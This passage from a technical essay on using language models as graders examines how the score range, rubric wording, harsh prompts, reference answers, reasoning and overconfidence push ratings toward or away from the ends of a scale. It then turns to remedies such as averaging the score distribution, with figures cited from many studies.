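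They then compared each answer's score on the other twelve ranges with its score on the 0 to 5 range. Of these scores, 14.2% differed by more than 10 points and 5.7% by more than 20. Scores shifted most on the unusual ranges, such as 0.74 to 1.48, where 24.0% differed by more than 10 points. The counts for each benchmark imply that about 10% of scores also shifted that much on the familiar 0 to 10 range, and about 11% on the 0 to 100 range.

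Rounding can't fully explain these shifts. If the grader gives only whole numbers from 0 to 5, each step is worth 20 converted points, so rounding a finer score to the nearest step changes it by at most 10. Ordinary variation between runs may account for some of the larger shifts.

After adding two more benchmarks, Kim and colleagues found that scores were less stable on tasks that called for a judgement of quality. On those tasks, 19.9% of scores shifted by more than 10 points, compared with 11.8% on problems with a checkable answer. The rate was 13.4% for GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions.

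On the 0 to 5 range, GPT-5-mini gave the maximum score to 78.9% of the answers. Many of those answers were probably correct, so this doesn't prove that it was too lenient. On the science questions and one of the mathematics sets, where the researchers knew which answers were right, it scored a correct answer higher than an incorrect one about 91% of the time, counting ties as half. But GPT-5-mini was grading its own answers, so it could have accepted its own mistakes, and there were no human ratings to compare with. The experiment shows that the range affects the scores, but not which range gives the most accurate ones.

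In a separate test, GPT-5-mini scored answers on a range from 6 to 7 and gave the maximum to 77.9% of them, much as it had on the 0 to 5 range. When the researchers moved the range to 6.2 to 7.2, it gave 58.5% of the answers a 7.0, its most common score. A 7.0 on this range converts to only 80 points out of 100. On average across the six benchmarks, 81.5% of the scores on the 6.2 to 7.2 range differed by more than 10 points from those on the 0 to 100 range, compared with 16.0% for the range from 6 to 7.

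The grader seems to have used 7.0 as a top score even though 7.2 was available. A tendency toward round numbers doesn't fully explain its scoring, because it gave 4.6 most often on a range from 3.7 to 4.7, and usually gave the exact maximum on a range from 1.3 to 2.04.

Kim and colleagues largely fixed the problem for mathematics by telling the grader to give the maximum to a fully correct answer, the minimum to a completely incorrect one and intermediate scores to partially correct ones. On the range from 6.2 to 7.2, this instruction cut the share of large shifts, measured against the 0 to 5 range, from 64.8% to 3.2% for the mathematics problems in MATH-500. For the science questions, the share fell from 83.5% to 22.5%, whereas listing every permitted score had reduced it only to 67.0%. For Arena-Hard, a set of difficult general requests, the share fell from 97.1% but remained high at 71.6%.

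The successful instruction defines the two ends of the scale but leaves the middle as vague as before. That is enough for a mathematics problem, where the answer is usually right or wrong, but replies to open-ended requests more often fall in between, as the hash-table answer does.

The choice of range matters less for comparing systems than for judging one answer. When the researchers graded eight models' answers on six different ranges, the models' order never changed on either benchmark tested, but their absolute scores did. GPT-5-mini averaged 97.4 on Arena-Hard with the 0 to 5 range and 89.9 with the 0.74 to 1.48 range, so whether it passed a threshold of 90 would depend on the range.

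Other graders differed widely in how sensitive they were to the change in range. On science and mathematics problems, switching between the same two ranges shifted 5.3% of Qwen3.7-Plus's scores and 12.7% of GPT-5.4's by more than 10 points. It shifted 99.1% of scores by that much for Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller and older model.

### Longer and shorter scales

Studies that include human ratings disagree about the best scale. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), twelve graduate students and six language models scored the same 150 items on three scales. The intraclass correlation between the students' and the models' average scores was 0.853 on the 0 to 5 scale, 0.840 on 0 to 100 and 0.805 on 0 to 10.

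Both groups could give fractions such as 3.7 on every range, and only the numbers at the ends differed, so those figures don't show that five or six levels work better than eleven. The ranking of the scales also varied by task. For answers to factual questions that invite common misconceptions, agreement was 0.565 on 0 to 5 and 0.404 on 0 to 10. For replies to open-ended questions, it was highest on 0 to 10. With 25 items per task, such differences could easily be due to chance.

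In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) found a slight advantage for finer scales. Ten recent models rated the sentiment and toxicity of sentences, and the researchers converted all the ratings to a range of 1 to 7. The average error was 0.44 points when the models used 0 to 1 with decimals or 0 to 100, and 0.55 when they used whole numbers from 1 to 7 or from −3 to 3. Rounding could explain much of this gap, because the human standard was an average of ten or fifteen people's ratings, such as 4.6, which a grader restricted to whole numbers can't match exactly.

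Vaugrante and Hagendorff also found that, on the scale from −3 to 3, the models rated sentences as more toxic than people did, by 0.31 points on average. They attribute this to the zero, which suggests "neutral" although it was meant to be the midpoint between harmless and highly toxic. Longer prompts that described each level reduced the error. Rating sentiment or toxicity does not require technical knowledge, so these effects may differ in size for explanations of hash tables.

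Adding levels to a scale doesn't make a grader detect more differences between answers. Lin's collection of examination questions included essays with a 26-level rubric. The six models that wrote essays had average scores within 0.04 of each other on a scale of 0 to 1, and the averages were just as close when the graders had no rubric. The scores may have been close because the essays were similar in quality.

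Higher agreement on a short scale doesn't by itself make the scale reliable, since raters can be expected to agree somewhat more often when there are fewer possible scores. To choose a scale for *PersistBench* (2026), a test of how chatbots use remembered information, researchers had three models grade 30 samples with rubrics of five to ten points. Exact agreement was highest with the five-point rubric, but it was still only 40%.

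The same caution applies to scales with only two levels. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and Tang (2026) report that a Qwen model agreed strongly with experts when labeling short science answers right or wrong, but agreed less as the rubric gained levels. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), which tests AI research agents, moving from three levels to two raised human–grader agreement by about 20 percentage points on macro F1, a measure that combines missed and false classifications and weights each category equally. The paper concludes that partial credit adds ambiguity. However, if the categories are equally common, random guessing scores about 0.33 with three categories and 0.50 with two, so most of a 20-point gain could come from having one fewer option.

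A binary verdict also discards information. The hash-table answer would get the same mark as a perfect one if it passed, and the same as a blank page if it failed. Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each required element avoids this.

### Exact matches, near misses and two kappas

Huang and colleagues validated their grader, GPT-5.4-mini, by having five experts score 135 of the proposed equations on the same five levels. The grader matched the experts' majority score on 90 equations (66.7%), was off by one level on 43, and was off by more than one level on two.

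Coming within one level is fairly easy on such a short scale. The researchers sampled the items evenly across the levels the grader gave, combining the two lowest because it rarely gave a 0. On a sample spread evenly over four levels, a grader that always answered 0.5 would come within one level about three quarters of the time. A one-level error can also matter, since a grader that gives 0.75 instead of 0.5 credits a model with a discovery it didn't make.

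The quadratic weighted kappa between the grader and the majority of five experts was 0.84. The experts' kappas with one another ranged from 0.74 to 0.90, but the grader's comparison was easier because it was with a majority rather than with one person at a time. Sampling evenly across the levels probably also raised the grader's kappa, because it included more proposals at the ends of the scale than a random sample might.

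In the same study, the grader also judged whether answers met separate scientific requirements, such as whether a formula gave only positive values. It matched the experts on 92% of 892 checks, with an unweighted kappa of 0.82. The weighted kappa of 0.84 for the five-level scores overstates how well five levels worked compared with two, because it gives the grader most of the credit for a near miss, and a yes-or-no check has no near misses. If chance agreement on the five-level scores was about 25%, as the even sampling implies, their unweighted kappa was only about 0.56.

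*RECITE* (Ro and Abbasi-Asl, 2026) found the opposite pattern when it tested whether language models could revise the rules for who may join a clinical trial. GPT-4o compared each revision with the real one and scored it from 0 to 4, using descriptions such as "major omissions", "notable gaps" and "minor differences". It also judged each revision correct or incorrect. Ten experts rated 160 of the revisions, producing 200 pairs of ratings. For the scores, weighted kappa between GPT-4o and the experts was 0.69, within the range of 0.53 to 0.82 among the experts. For the binary verdicts, unweighted kappa was 0.29.

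Ro and Abbasi-Asl chose the 0 to 4 score as their main measure, partly because a binary verdict discards partial agreement. That is a reasonable argument for keeping the levels, but the two kappas don't show that GPT-4o was worse at binary judgements, because only one is weighted and the binary verdict was a different and much stricter test. When GPT-4o graded its own revisions, 75.3% of them scored 3 or more, but only about 20% counted as correct.

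Rare verdicts make a high kappa harder to reach. If a grader and an expert each accept 20% of the revisions, they will agree on 68% of them by chance, and an actual agreement of 77% gives a kappa of 0.28. If each accepted half, the same 77% agreement would give a kappa of 0.54. The binary kappa is also very uncertain, with a standard deviation of 0.29, as large as the kappa.

Which system looks better can depend on how strict the verdict is. GPT-4o's revisions had a higher average score than Llama 3.1 70B's (0.745 of the maximum against 0.691), but Llama's revisions earned the top score more often (37.2% against 25.0%) and counted as correct more often (38% against 20%).

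A fairer comparison would turn the same scores into binary verdicts by applying one pass mark to both the experts and the grader, though the result would still depend on the pass mark. In Case B, where the grader gave only 1s and 5s, weighted kappa was 0.80. If a pass requires at least a 4, the examiner and the grader agree on 90 of the 100 answers, and the binary kappa is also 0.80. If a pass requires a 5, they agree on 70, and the binary kappa falls to 0.40.

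## Why ratings pile up at the ends of the scale

Cases A and B use an invented grader that gives only ones and fives. Real graders can come close to this, and researchers then often call the ratings bimodal, meaning that they have two separate peaks. But the word has two meanings, and a check for one can miss ratings that are bimodal only in the other sense.

### Two meanings of "bimodal"

A rating distribution shows how often a grader gives each score across many answers, while a score distribution shows how probable the grader is to give each score to a single answer. Either can have two peaks when the other has one.

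Suppose a grader marks 100 answers about hash tables, picking each score at random according to the probabilities it assigns to the possible scores. If half of the answers are perfect, half are worthless, and the grader always puts all its probability on the correct score, it gives 50 ones and 50 fives. If instead all 100 answers resemble the one that denies collisions, and the grader assigns each a probability of 0.5 for a 1 and 0.5 for a 5, it again gives about 50 of each.

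A second run tells the two situations apart. In the first, every answer gets the same score again. In the second, about half of the answers move by four points. The variance of the ratings has a part for each situation:

variance of ratings = variance of the answers' expected scores + average variance of the score distributions

With the perfect and worthless answers, the first part is 4 and the second is 0. With the 100 similar answers, every expected score is 3, so the first part is 0 and the second is 4. An evaluator who can't see the probabilities can estimate both parts by grading each answer several times.

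A two-peaked score distribution may not show up in the ratings. If each of 100 similar answers had a probability of 0.55 for a score of 5 and 0.45 for another score, and the evaluator took the most probable score, every answer would get a 5.

People can divide in the same way over one answer. Akarajaradwong and colleagues describe a disputed Thai bar examination essay that the three examiners marked 1, 7 and 8 out of 10. The three leading models gave it between 5.5 and 6, close to the examiners' average of 5.3 but not to any examiner's mark.

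Ratings can also form two peaks away from the ends of the scale. In the same study, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave every essay either 3.5 or 7.5.

### Two simple measures

An evaluator who has human ratings for the same answers can measure the problem with two fractions:

extreme share = ratings at the lowest or highest level / all ratings

middle use = answers that both humans and grader put at a level in between / answers that humans put at a level in between

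The table applies them to Cases A and B, including Case B's second grader, which uses the whole scale but is usually off by one point.

| | Extreme share, examiner | Extreme share, grader | Middle use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A, grader using 1 and 5 | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Case B, grader using 1 and 5 | 40% | 100% | 0% |
| Case B, grader off by one point | 40% | 40% | 67% |

The grader's extreme share means little unless it is compared with the examiner's. Even then, it can hide a problem. In Case A the two shares differ by only 10 points, but the grader's middle use is zero, meaning that it fails on every middling answer. The two measures work best together, because middle use can also mislead on its own. A grader that gave every answer a 3 would have a middle use of 100%.

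### The Linux examination

Alonso-Carracedo and colleagues published enough counts to calculate the extreme share for human graders and four models. Second-year computer engineering students had 90 minutes for 16 exercises on Linux commands. Three instructors independently marked 1,200 of the answers, using a rubric that lists accepted solutions, common mistakes and the deduction for each mistake. GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.0 Pro and GLM 5 then marked the same answers, once without the rubric and once with it.

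Each exercise was worth between 0.25 and 1.25 points. The researchers converted every mark to a percentage of the maximum and sorted the percentages into ten bins, the lowest for marks below 10% and the highest for marks of 90% or more. The shares below are their counts divided by 1,200.

| Grader | Lowest bin | Highest bin | Share in the two end bins | Share of exact zeros and full marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
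| Instructors | 334 | 521 | 71.3% | 75.6% |
| GPT 5.2, no rubric | 183 | 319 | 41.8% | 36.0% |
| GPT 5.2, rubric | 223 | 441 | 55.3% | 49.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no rubric | 256 | 362 | 51.5% | 48.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, rubric | 239 | 381 | 51.7% | 49.9% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro, no rubric | 348 | 406 | 62.8% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro, rubric | 330 | 487 | 68.1% | 64.9% |
| GLM 5, no rubric | 295 | 361 | 54.7% | 52.8% |
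| GLM 5, rubric | 319 | 425 | 62.0% | 59.5% |

The instructors' marks were even more bimodal than the ratings of Gemini and GLM, which Alonso-Carracedo and colleagues rightly describe as strongly bimodal. Every model, with either prompt, gave fewer extreme marks than the instructors did.

The instructors' two percentages look inconsistent, because every zero or full mark should fall in an end bin. They probably differ because the bins use the average of the three instructors' marks, while the last column counts each instructor's zero and full marks separately and then averages the counts. If two instructors give full marks and the third gives half, the average falls below the highest bin. The last column is therefore the fairer comparison between one instructor and one model, and the gap is wider there.

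The reported total of 1,200 answers also doesn't quite match the apparent class size. The percentages of students in each grade band, such as 1.1%, 2.3% and 5.7%, fit a class of 87, which would have produced 1,392 answers if every student had answered all 16 exercises. Blank answers might account for the difference, but the researchers don't explain it or give the count for every bin. Dividing by 1,392 would lower the instructors' share in the end bins to 61% and the highest model share to 59%, without changing the order of the graders.

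In another discrepancy, Alonso-Carracedo and colleagues write that the rubric reduced GPT 5.2's zeros by 59, but their table shows an increase of 41, from 172 to 213. The bin counts match the table.

The comparison between prompts also needs care, because the method description and the printed templates are inconsistent. According to the description, only the prompt with the rubric included a correct answer, but the template for the "no rubric" prompt also ends with a slot for one. If the template is accurate, the experiment shows only what a rubric adds when the grader already has a correct answer. Both templates also include instructions to penalise omissions and to give partial credit only when the answer shows understanding, which may have reduced the number of middling marks.

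On this examination, models tended to agree better with the instructors when they gave a larger share of extreme marks. The rubric moved GPT, Gemini and GLM towards the ends of the scale, and their intraclass correlations with the instructors rose. Gemini with the rubric had the largest extreme share and agreed best with the instructors. Across the eight combinations of model and prompt, the extreme share and the intraclass correlation have a correlation of about 0.7. Trying to flatten the two peaks in Gemini's marks would probably have made the marks worse.

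When Claude had the rubric, it gave about half marks to 181 answers, compared with 133 for the instructors, but the 181 may not include the instructors' 133. The published counts don't include a table of human marks against model marks, so we can't calculate how often the two agreed on middle marks.

### Graders that avoid the ends

In several other studies, models have the opposite problem: their grades vary too little. Lundgren (2024), in *Large Language Models in Student Assessment*, had GPT-4 grade 60 master's essays in political science from 1 to 7. The teachers' grades had a standard deviation of 1.47. GPT-4's had standard deviations between 0.45 and 0.81, depending on the prompt, even though its average grades were close to the teachers'. Even the widest spread, from a prompt that included two graded essays and the expected distribution of grades, was little more than half the teachers'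 spread.

Lundgren calls this risk aversion, but a narrow spread can simply mean that a grader can't tell the essays apart. If a grader's scores correlate with human scores at *r*, then the spread that gives the smallest squared error is:

best standard deviation = *r* × standard deviation of the human scores

With one of the prompts, GPT-4's correlation with the teachers was 0.31. The best standard deviation for its grades was therefore 0.31 × 1.47 = 0.46, and the actual one was 0.45. With the other three prompts, GPT-4's grades were more spread out than the formula's best value. For the grader in Case B, the same formula gives a best standard deviation of 1.2, but the actual one is 2.

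Jordan, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *MAGIC*, found a similar pattern with Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, on 48 essays from practice material for the GRE, a graduate admissions test. The model scored five qualities of each essay from 0 to 6, using a separate call for each. Its scores clustered near the middle, while people used the whole range. Essays in practice material usually illustrate different levels of performance, so the human scores may have been more spread out than in a real exam. Overall agreement was still good, with a weighted kappa of 0.81 when a further call combined the five scores into one.

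The clearest evidence that models avoid the ends of the scale comes from drawings rather than essays. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (Zhang, Elluri and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet scored clock faces that older people had drawn as a test for cognitive impairment. The scale ran from 0 to 5, with a description of every level, and the researchers picked about 100 drawings at each human score. GPT-5 gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that human raters had scored 0. Of the 100 drawings that human raters had scored 5, it gave a 4 to 60 and a 5 to only 22.

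GPT-5 did use the top score, giving a 5 to 26 of the drawings that deserved a 4. When Zhang and colleagues added 30 scored drawings to the prompt, five for each level, the share of fives that GPT-5 scored correctly rose from 22% to 52%, but the share for zeros rose only from 35% to 41%. They also removed medical language from the prompt to test whether it was making the model cautious, and the share of correct fives fell to 5%.

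Other results also don't show scores piling up at both ends of the scale. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* cites a study of psychology essays in which machine marks were more lenient than instructors' marks on weak work and harsher on strong work. At EPFL, GPT-4 gave the two middle grades more often than the staff did. In *JudgeSense* (2026), 25 graders rated coherence on five levels; 13 used all five and 12 used four. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), scores formed a single peak near the top of the scale.

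The same model can also give mostly extreme ratings on one task and mostly middling ones on another. Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, had five recent models, including GPT 5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, rate three kinds of text on sixteen scales. They divided each scale into equal thirds. When the models rated the sentiment of film reviews, only 8% to 27% of the texts landed in the middle third, depending on the scale. When they rated the political leaning of sentences from the news, 44% to 67% landed there. The prompts had the same structure, and the one for political leaning told the models to use the full scale, including its ends, when the evidence supported it.

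When language models grade long essays and other material that varies by degree, they more often give too few extreme ratings than too many, so they have no general tendency toward extreme scores. Ratings can be expected to pile up at both ends when answers are short and either work or don't, and those ratings may be correct. The pile-up is more likely to be a fault when human raters give many middling scores to the same answers, as in Case B, or when the prompt discourages partial credit.

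Several mechanisms could make ratings pile up at the ends of the scale when they shouldn't, and more than one may affect the same grader. An evaluator has to change one thing at a time to tell them apart.

### Answers that are right or wrong

The simplest possibility is that the grader is accurate and few answers deserve a middling score. This is well supported for the Linux examination, where three instructors who agreed closely gave zero or full marks to about three quarters of the answers. Alonso-Carracedo and colleagues explain that a command usually either works or fails. Film reviews may be similar, since most reviewers either like a film or don't, and the models' sentiment ratings in the study by Jo and colleagues were close to the human ones.

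Scoring answers written to a known quality is a better test of the grader than comparing its extreme share with that of human raters. A matching share does not rule out a fault in the grader, as Case A shows, and the comparison does not help if the human raters are just as reluctant to use the middle of the scale. For the hash-table question, the evaluator can write five answers that contain none, one, two, three or all four of the required elements, with no false statements. Under the rubric in the earlier prompt, they deserve 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. If the grader gives roughly those scores, it can use the middle of the scale, and the extreme ratings on real answers probably reflect the answers. If its scores jump from 1 to 5 somewhere along the series, the cause lies in the grader or its prompt.

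### Middle levels without a clear meaning

The middle levels of an accuracy scale are harder to check than the ends, so a grader may settle on whichever end seems closer. This conjecture is reasonable, but the evidence for it is mixed.

In the Linux study, the rubric specified deductions for common mistakes, which should have made the middle of the scale clearer. As the conjecture predicts, the number of answers that Claude gave about half marks doubled, from 90 to 181. But the number rose only from 109 to 121 for GPT and fell from 177 to 173 for GLM, and both models' marks became more extreme. Describing the middle levels also made little difference to the correlations that Yamauchi and colleagues measured.

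A vaguely defined middle level can even attract ratings. Jo and colleagues told the models to use the midpoint whenever the evidence on political leaning was absent, mixed or unclear, and many ratings fell in the middle third of the scale. A grader that can't determine whether a technical answer is right could use the middle level in the same way.

The numbers on the scale may also change how models interpret its levels. In the same study, models put 47% to 52% of online comments in the most toxic third of continuous scales centred on zero, such as −5 to 5, compared with 12% to 22% on continuous scales without negative numbers. Jo and colleagues suggest that the models treated zero as "not toxic", although it was meant to be the midpoint. The models would then rate harmless comments in the middle of the scale and fit all the toxic ones into the upper half.

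To test whether vaguely defined levels make ratings pile up at the ends of the scale, an evaluator can have the same model grade the same answers twice, changing only the descriptions of 2, 3 and 4. One version uses "mostly wrong", "partly right" and "mostly right". The other lists what an answer must contain to earn each level. If the model gives more middle scores with the second version, and gives them to the answers that deserve them, vague descriptions were part of the cause.

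### One error that settles the score

A grader may also stop evaluating an answer once it finds something decisive. In the hash-table answer, the claim that collisions are impossible could outweigh three correct elements and bring the score down to 1. If the grader overlooks the claim, the same answer could get a 5.

A prompt can cause ratings to pile up at the ends of the scale. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026) tested graders on code that 570 students wrote for a computer vision examination. Two people marked each student's work out of 35, and their totals differed by 2.61 points on average. The researchers then added three sentences to the start of the grading prompt. The first described the model as a harsh teaching assistant, the second told it to award the minimum defensible score for faulty work, and the third read: "Never give partial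 credit if the task does not run correctly."

With this opening, 14 of 17 open models were off by 8 points or more on average. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 24B gave almost every student zero. Commercial models also became stricter, but they did not give nearly everyone zero. GPT-5.5's average error rose from 2.43 to 4.43 points, and Claude Opus 5's from 3.54 to 5.17.

Habibullah and colleagues traced the problem to two instructions in the prompt, one against partial credit and one about the minimum score. Replacing "harsh" with "fair" while keeping those instructions didn't fix Mistral Small 24B's grading. In a test on three models, the instruction against partial credit was enough by itself to make Llama and Mistral give zeros, while the minimum-score instruction did more to worsen Qwen2.5-Coder 32B's grading.

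Some of the models gave a score of zero to work they had recognised as partly correct. The researchers read the explanations from two of the runs and found points listed for partial credit in 20% of the zero-scored submissions from one run and 43% from the other. In these cases, the model applied the rubric in its explanation but followed the harsh instruction when it set the score.

These graders' ratings piled up at only one end of the scale, and the effect depended on the examination. On a second examination, in machine learning, the same three-sentence instruction made ten models less accurate and seven more accurate, mostly because those seven had been too generous before. The experiment shows that an instruction about partial credit can empty the middle of the scale. It is still a conjecture that graders treat single errors as decisive without such an instruction.

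An evaluator can test whether a single false claim determines the score by adding the same claim to answers of different quality. For example, the evaluator could grade the hash-table answers with one, two and three correct elements, each with and without the false sentence about collisions. If the sentence lowers each score by about the same number of points, the grader is weighing it against the rest of the answer. If all three scores drop to the same low value, the sentence alone is determining the score. A rubric that caps such answers at 2, like the one in the earlier prompt, would produce this second result by design.

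### A match with the reference answer

The reference answer can also push ratings to the ends of the scale. A grader that looks for a match may give full marks to an answer that resembles the reference and very low marks to a correct answer that takes another route.

Alonso-Carracedo and colleagues saw this when they read individual answers. The models deducted marks for file names and paths that differed from the reference solution, even when the student had correctly created those files in an earlier exercise. The instructors knew about the earlier files, but the models marked each exercise without seeing the others. Some of the models' zeros were therefore wrong, although the researchers don't report how many.

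Removing the reference solution from the prompt gives a rough idea of its influence. When Habibullah and colleagues did this with Gemini Flash-Lite, a cheap commercial model, its marks went from an average of 1.78 points too low to 3.30 points too high. Removing the solution from the prompt for Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, which had been marking far too low, helped considerably on the first examination but not on the second. These are changes in the average mark, so they don't establish that the reference pushed marks to both ends of the scale.

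A more direct test is to keep the reference fixed and grade two different correct answers to the hash-table question. One could follow the reference closely, describing buckets and collisions. The other could explain that lookup time grows with the number of items per bucket, and that enlarging the table keeps that number roughly constant. If an expert considers the two equally good but the grader gives them a 5 and a 2, the grader is rewarding resemblance to the reference.

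### An explanation that commits the model

When a model reasons before giving a score, its score distribution narrows. Wang and colleagues saw this in every comparison they made with GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B. They attribute it to the model committing to one of the many lines of reasoning it could have written.

A grader may commit strongly to its explanation because the explanation is its own output. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that models trained to follow instructions are significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the same answer comes from the user. A grader that has written "this is a fundamental error" may therefore treat that judgement as more certain than if someone else had written it.

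A narrow distribution can centre on any score. If the explanation concludes that the answer is half right, the probability gathers on 3. Reasoning also need not change how often each score occurs over many runs. Suppose the hash-table answer has a 30% chance of a 1 and a 40% chance of a 5 when the grader doesn't reason. With reasoning, 30% of the explanations might lead firmly to a 1 and 40% firmly to a 5. The overall distribution is the same, but the grader's doubt is no longer visible in any single run.

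Reasoning sometimes helps a grader that gives too many low marks. With the harsh opening, Gemini Flash-Lite's average error in the computer vision examination fell from 5.75 points to 3.73 when Habibullah and colleagues let the model reason before answering. This result covers only one model and concerns the size of errors rather than the share of extreme scores, but it doesn't fit the idea that reasoning generally drives scores to the ends of the scale.

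The narrowing is well established, but its role in extreme ratings is conjecture. To test it, the evaluator can grade each answer about 20 times with reasoning and 20 times without, then compare the share of extreme scores across all runs in each condition. If the share is higher with reasoning, the explanations are pushing scores towards the ends of the scale; if the shares are equal, reasoning has only hidden the model's uncertainty. To test whether it matters that the model wrote the explanation itself, the evaluator can present that explanation in the prompt as another marker's comments and see whether the score distribution widens.

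### Taking the most probable score

Even a grader whose probabilities change smoothly with quality can produce ratings of only 1 and 5. Suppose it always puts a total probability of 0.2 on the scores 2, 3 and 4, split equally. It divides the other 0.8 between 1 and 5 according to the quality of the answer, *t*, which runs from 0 for a worthless answer to 1 for a perfect one:

*p*(1) = 0.8 × (1 − *t*)

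*p*(5) = 0.8 × *t*

expected score = 1.4 + 3.2*t*

As quality improves, the expected score rises steadily from 1.4 to 4.6, but the most probable score stays at 1 until *t* reaches 0.5 and then jumps to 5. An answer with *t* = 0.45 therefore gets a 1 and an answer with *t* = 0.55 gets a 5, although their expected scores are 2.84 and 3.16. This grader would behave much like the one in Case B, but only because of how the evaluator reads its output.

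This mechanism follows from arithmetic, but how much it matters in practice is an open question. Wang and colleagues provide some evidence from pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. When GPT-4o scored the answers on a nine-point scale without reasoning, its most probable score was the same for both answers in 17% of the pairs. In 72% of those tied pairs, the expected score was higher for the better answer. For Llama 3.1 8B, 35% of the pairs were tied, and the expected score was higher for the better answer in 69% of them. The most probable score therefore hid real differences, though they don't report how many of the ties were at an end of the scale.

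Taking the most probable score exaggerates whatever peak is already there, so it can also crowd ratings into the middle of the scale. If most of the score distributions peak at 3, the example of a dominant score that Liu and colleagues gave for G-Eval, most of the ratings will be 3.

Ratings may pile up at the ends of the scale because the evaluator records a single score and discards the probabilities the model gave to the others. This is the easiest explanation to test when token probabilities are available, because it needs no new grading. The evaluator calculates expected scores from the probabilities of the same run. If the answers that humans rated 2, 3 or 4 get middling expected scores, the model was uncertain and the recorded scores hid this. If the expected scores are also close to 1 and 5, the pile-up was already present in the model's probabilities and has an earlier cause.

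### Overconfidence from later training

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then train it to follow instructions and give replies that people prefer, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. This later training can make the model's probabilities overconfident, so that options it gives a 95% probability are right much less often than that.

OpenAI reported an early example in 2023. In its GPT-4 report, the model's confidence in its answers to multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before post-training, but the match was clearly worse afterwards. Newer work has found the same effect in other models.

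In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five open models on 22,267 factual questions, before and after this later training. They counted wrong answers to which the model gave a probability of at least 95%. The original versions produced between 38 and 104 of these, and the trained versions between 560 and 2,061, which is 10 to 35 times as many, depending on the model. When the researchers sampled ten more answers to the same questions, the trained models repeated the same false answer in 68% of cases. Repeated runs would therefore often fail to reveal that the model was wrong.

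The reward used in training may be one cause of extreme ratings. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes earlier research in which reward models often favoured confident replies, whether or not those replies were correct.

None of this research involved grading. Squaring each probability and dividing by the sum of the squares, which has the same effect as a temperature of 0.5, shows what overconfidence could do to a score distribution. For the original hash-table answer, the combined probability of a 1 or a 5 rises from 70% to 88%. But for an answer with probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.60, 0.15 and 0.05, the probability of a 3 rises from 60% to 88%. Overconfidence raises the probability of the score the grader already favours, so it pushes ratings to the ends only if the grader already favours an extreme score.

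Zhang and colleagues suggest that models may avoid the ends of the scale because they learn from human preferences. People tend to avoid extreme ratings, and a model trained on their judgements might do the same. This is also a guess, but if such training could equally plausibly lead models to avoid extreme ratings, it isn't sufficient to explain why they give them.

Researchers could test whether later training causes extreme ratings by grading the same answers with an open model before and after that training. Both versions would need the same prompt with several marked examples, because the earlier version can't reliably follow instructions. If the training is responsible, the later version should give a larger share of extreme ratings, even when both versions rank the answers in much the same order. Until someone runs this test on technical answers, the link between overconfidence and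 extreme ratings is a conjecture.

### What extreme ratings do to comparisons between models

The grader in Case B moves every score to the nearer end of the scale and splits the threes evenly between the two ends. Whatever the cause, this distorts comparisons between the systems it grades. The table shows the average score it would give each of four systems.

| System | Scores its answers deserve | True average | Grader's average |
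|---|---|---|---|
| P | all 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Q | all 4 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| R | all 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| S | 40% threes and 60% fives | 4.2 | 4.2 |

If P, Q and R are successive versions of a chatbot near the top of the scale, each one point better than the last, a grader may report a gain of two points from P to Q and none from Q to R. The chatbot's developers would then conclude that Q was a breakthrough and R was no improvement. The same happens at the bottom of the scale, where an improvement from 1 to 2 disappears and one from 2 to 3 looks twice as large as it is.

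The grader also scores Q 0.8 points above S, although S is slightly better on average. Its scores favor a system that is reliably almost right over one that is often perfect and sometimes mediocre. A user might prefer Q, but the evaluator who reports these averages hasn't chosen that preference and may not know that the averages reflect it.

Grading more answers won't correct any of these errors, because they aren't random. Extreme ratings also add random error. Each of P's answers gets a 1 or a 5, so the ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points, and the average of 100 answers has a standard error of 0.2. The second grader in Case B gives the same answers a 2 or a 4, which halves the standard error. The grader that uses only 1 and 5 would need four times as many answers to measure P's average as precisely.

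A grader that avoids the ends of the scale can miss the same differences. GPT-5 gave its top score to slightly more of the clock drawings that deserved a 4 than of those that deserved a 5, so counting top scores would have made the better drawings look worse.

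## Ways to recover intermediate ratings

When a grader doesn't give intermediate scores to answers that deserve them, an evaluator can either extract more information from the grader's output or change the grading task. Extracting more information takes less work, but it recovers only distinctions that the grader already makes.

### Averaging the score distribution

The simplest remedy is to record the expected score instead of the most probable one. If the model's interface returns token probabilities, this needs no extra grading.

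Wang and colleagues tested it with four graders: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Prometheus 2 7B. They used two sets of paired replies in which people had established which reply was better. The 2,985 pairs from RewardBench cover chat, safety and reasoning, and the 1,132 pairs from MT-Bench are ones on which the human raters were unanimous. The grader scored each reply separately from 1 to 9. For each pair, a method earned one point if the better reply got the higher score and half a point for a tie. The table shows the percentage of points each method earned with two of the graders.

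| Grader and test set | Most probable score, with reasoning | Expected score, with reasoning | Most probable score, no reasoning | Expected score, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, RewardBench | 85.1 | 87.4 | 84.0 | 88.0 |
| GPT-4o, MT-Bench | 81.9 | 83.6 | 80.5 | 83.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RewardBench | 69.6 | 72.7 | 72.2 | 79.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MT-Bench | 74.9 | 78.7 | 71.9 | 81.5 |

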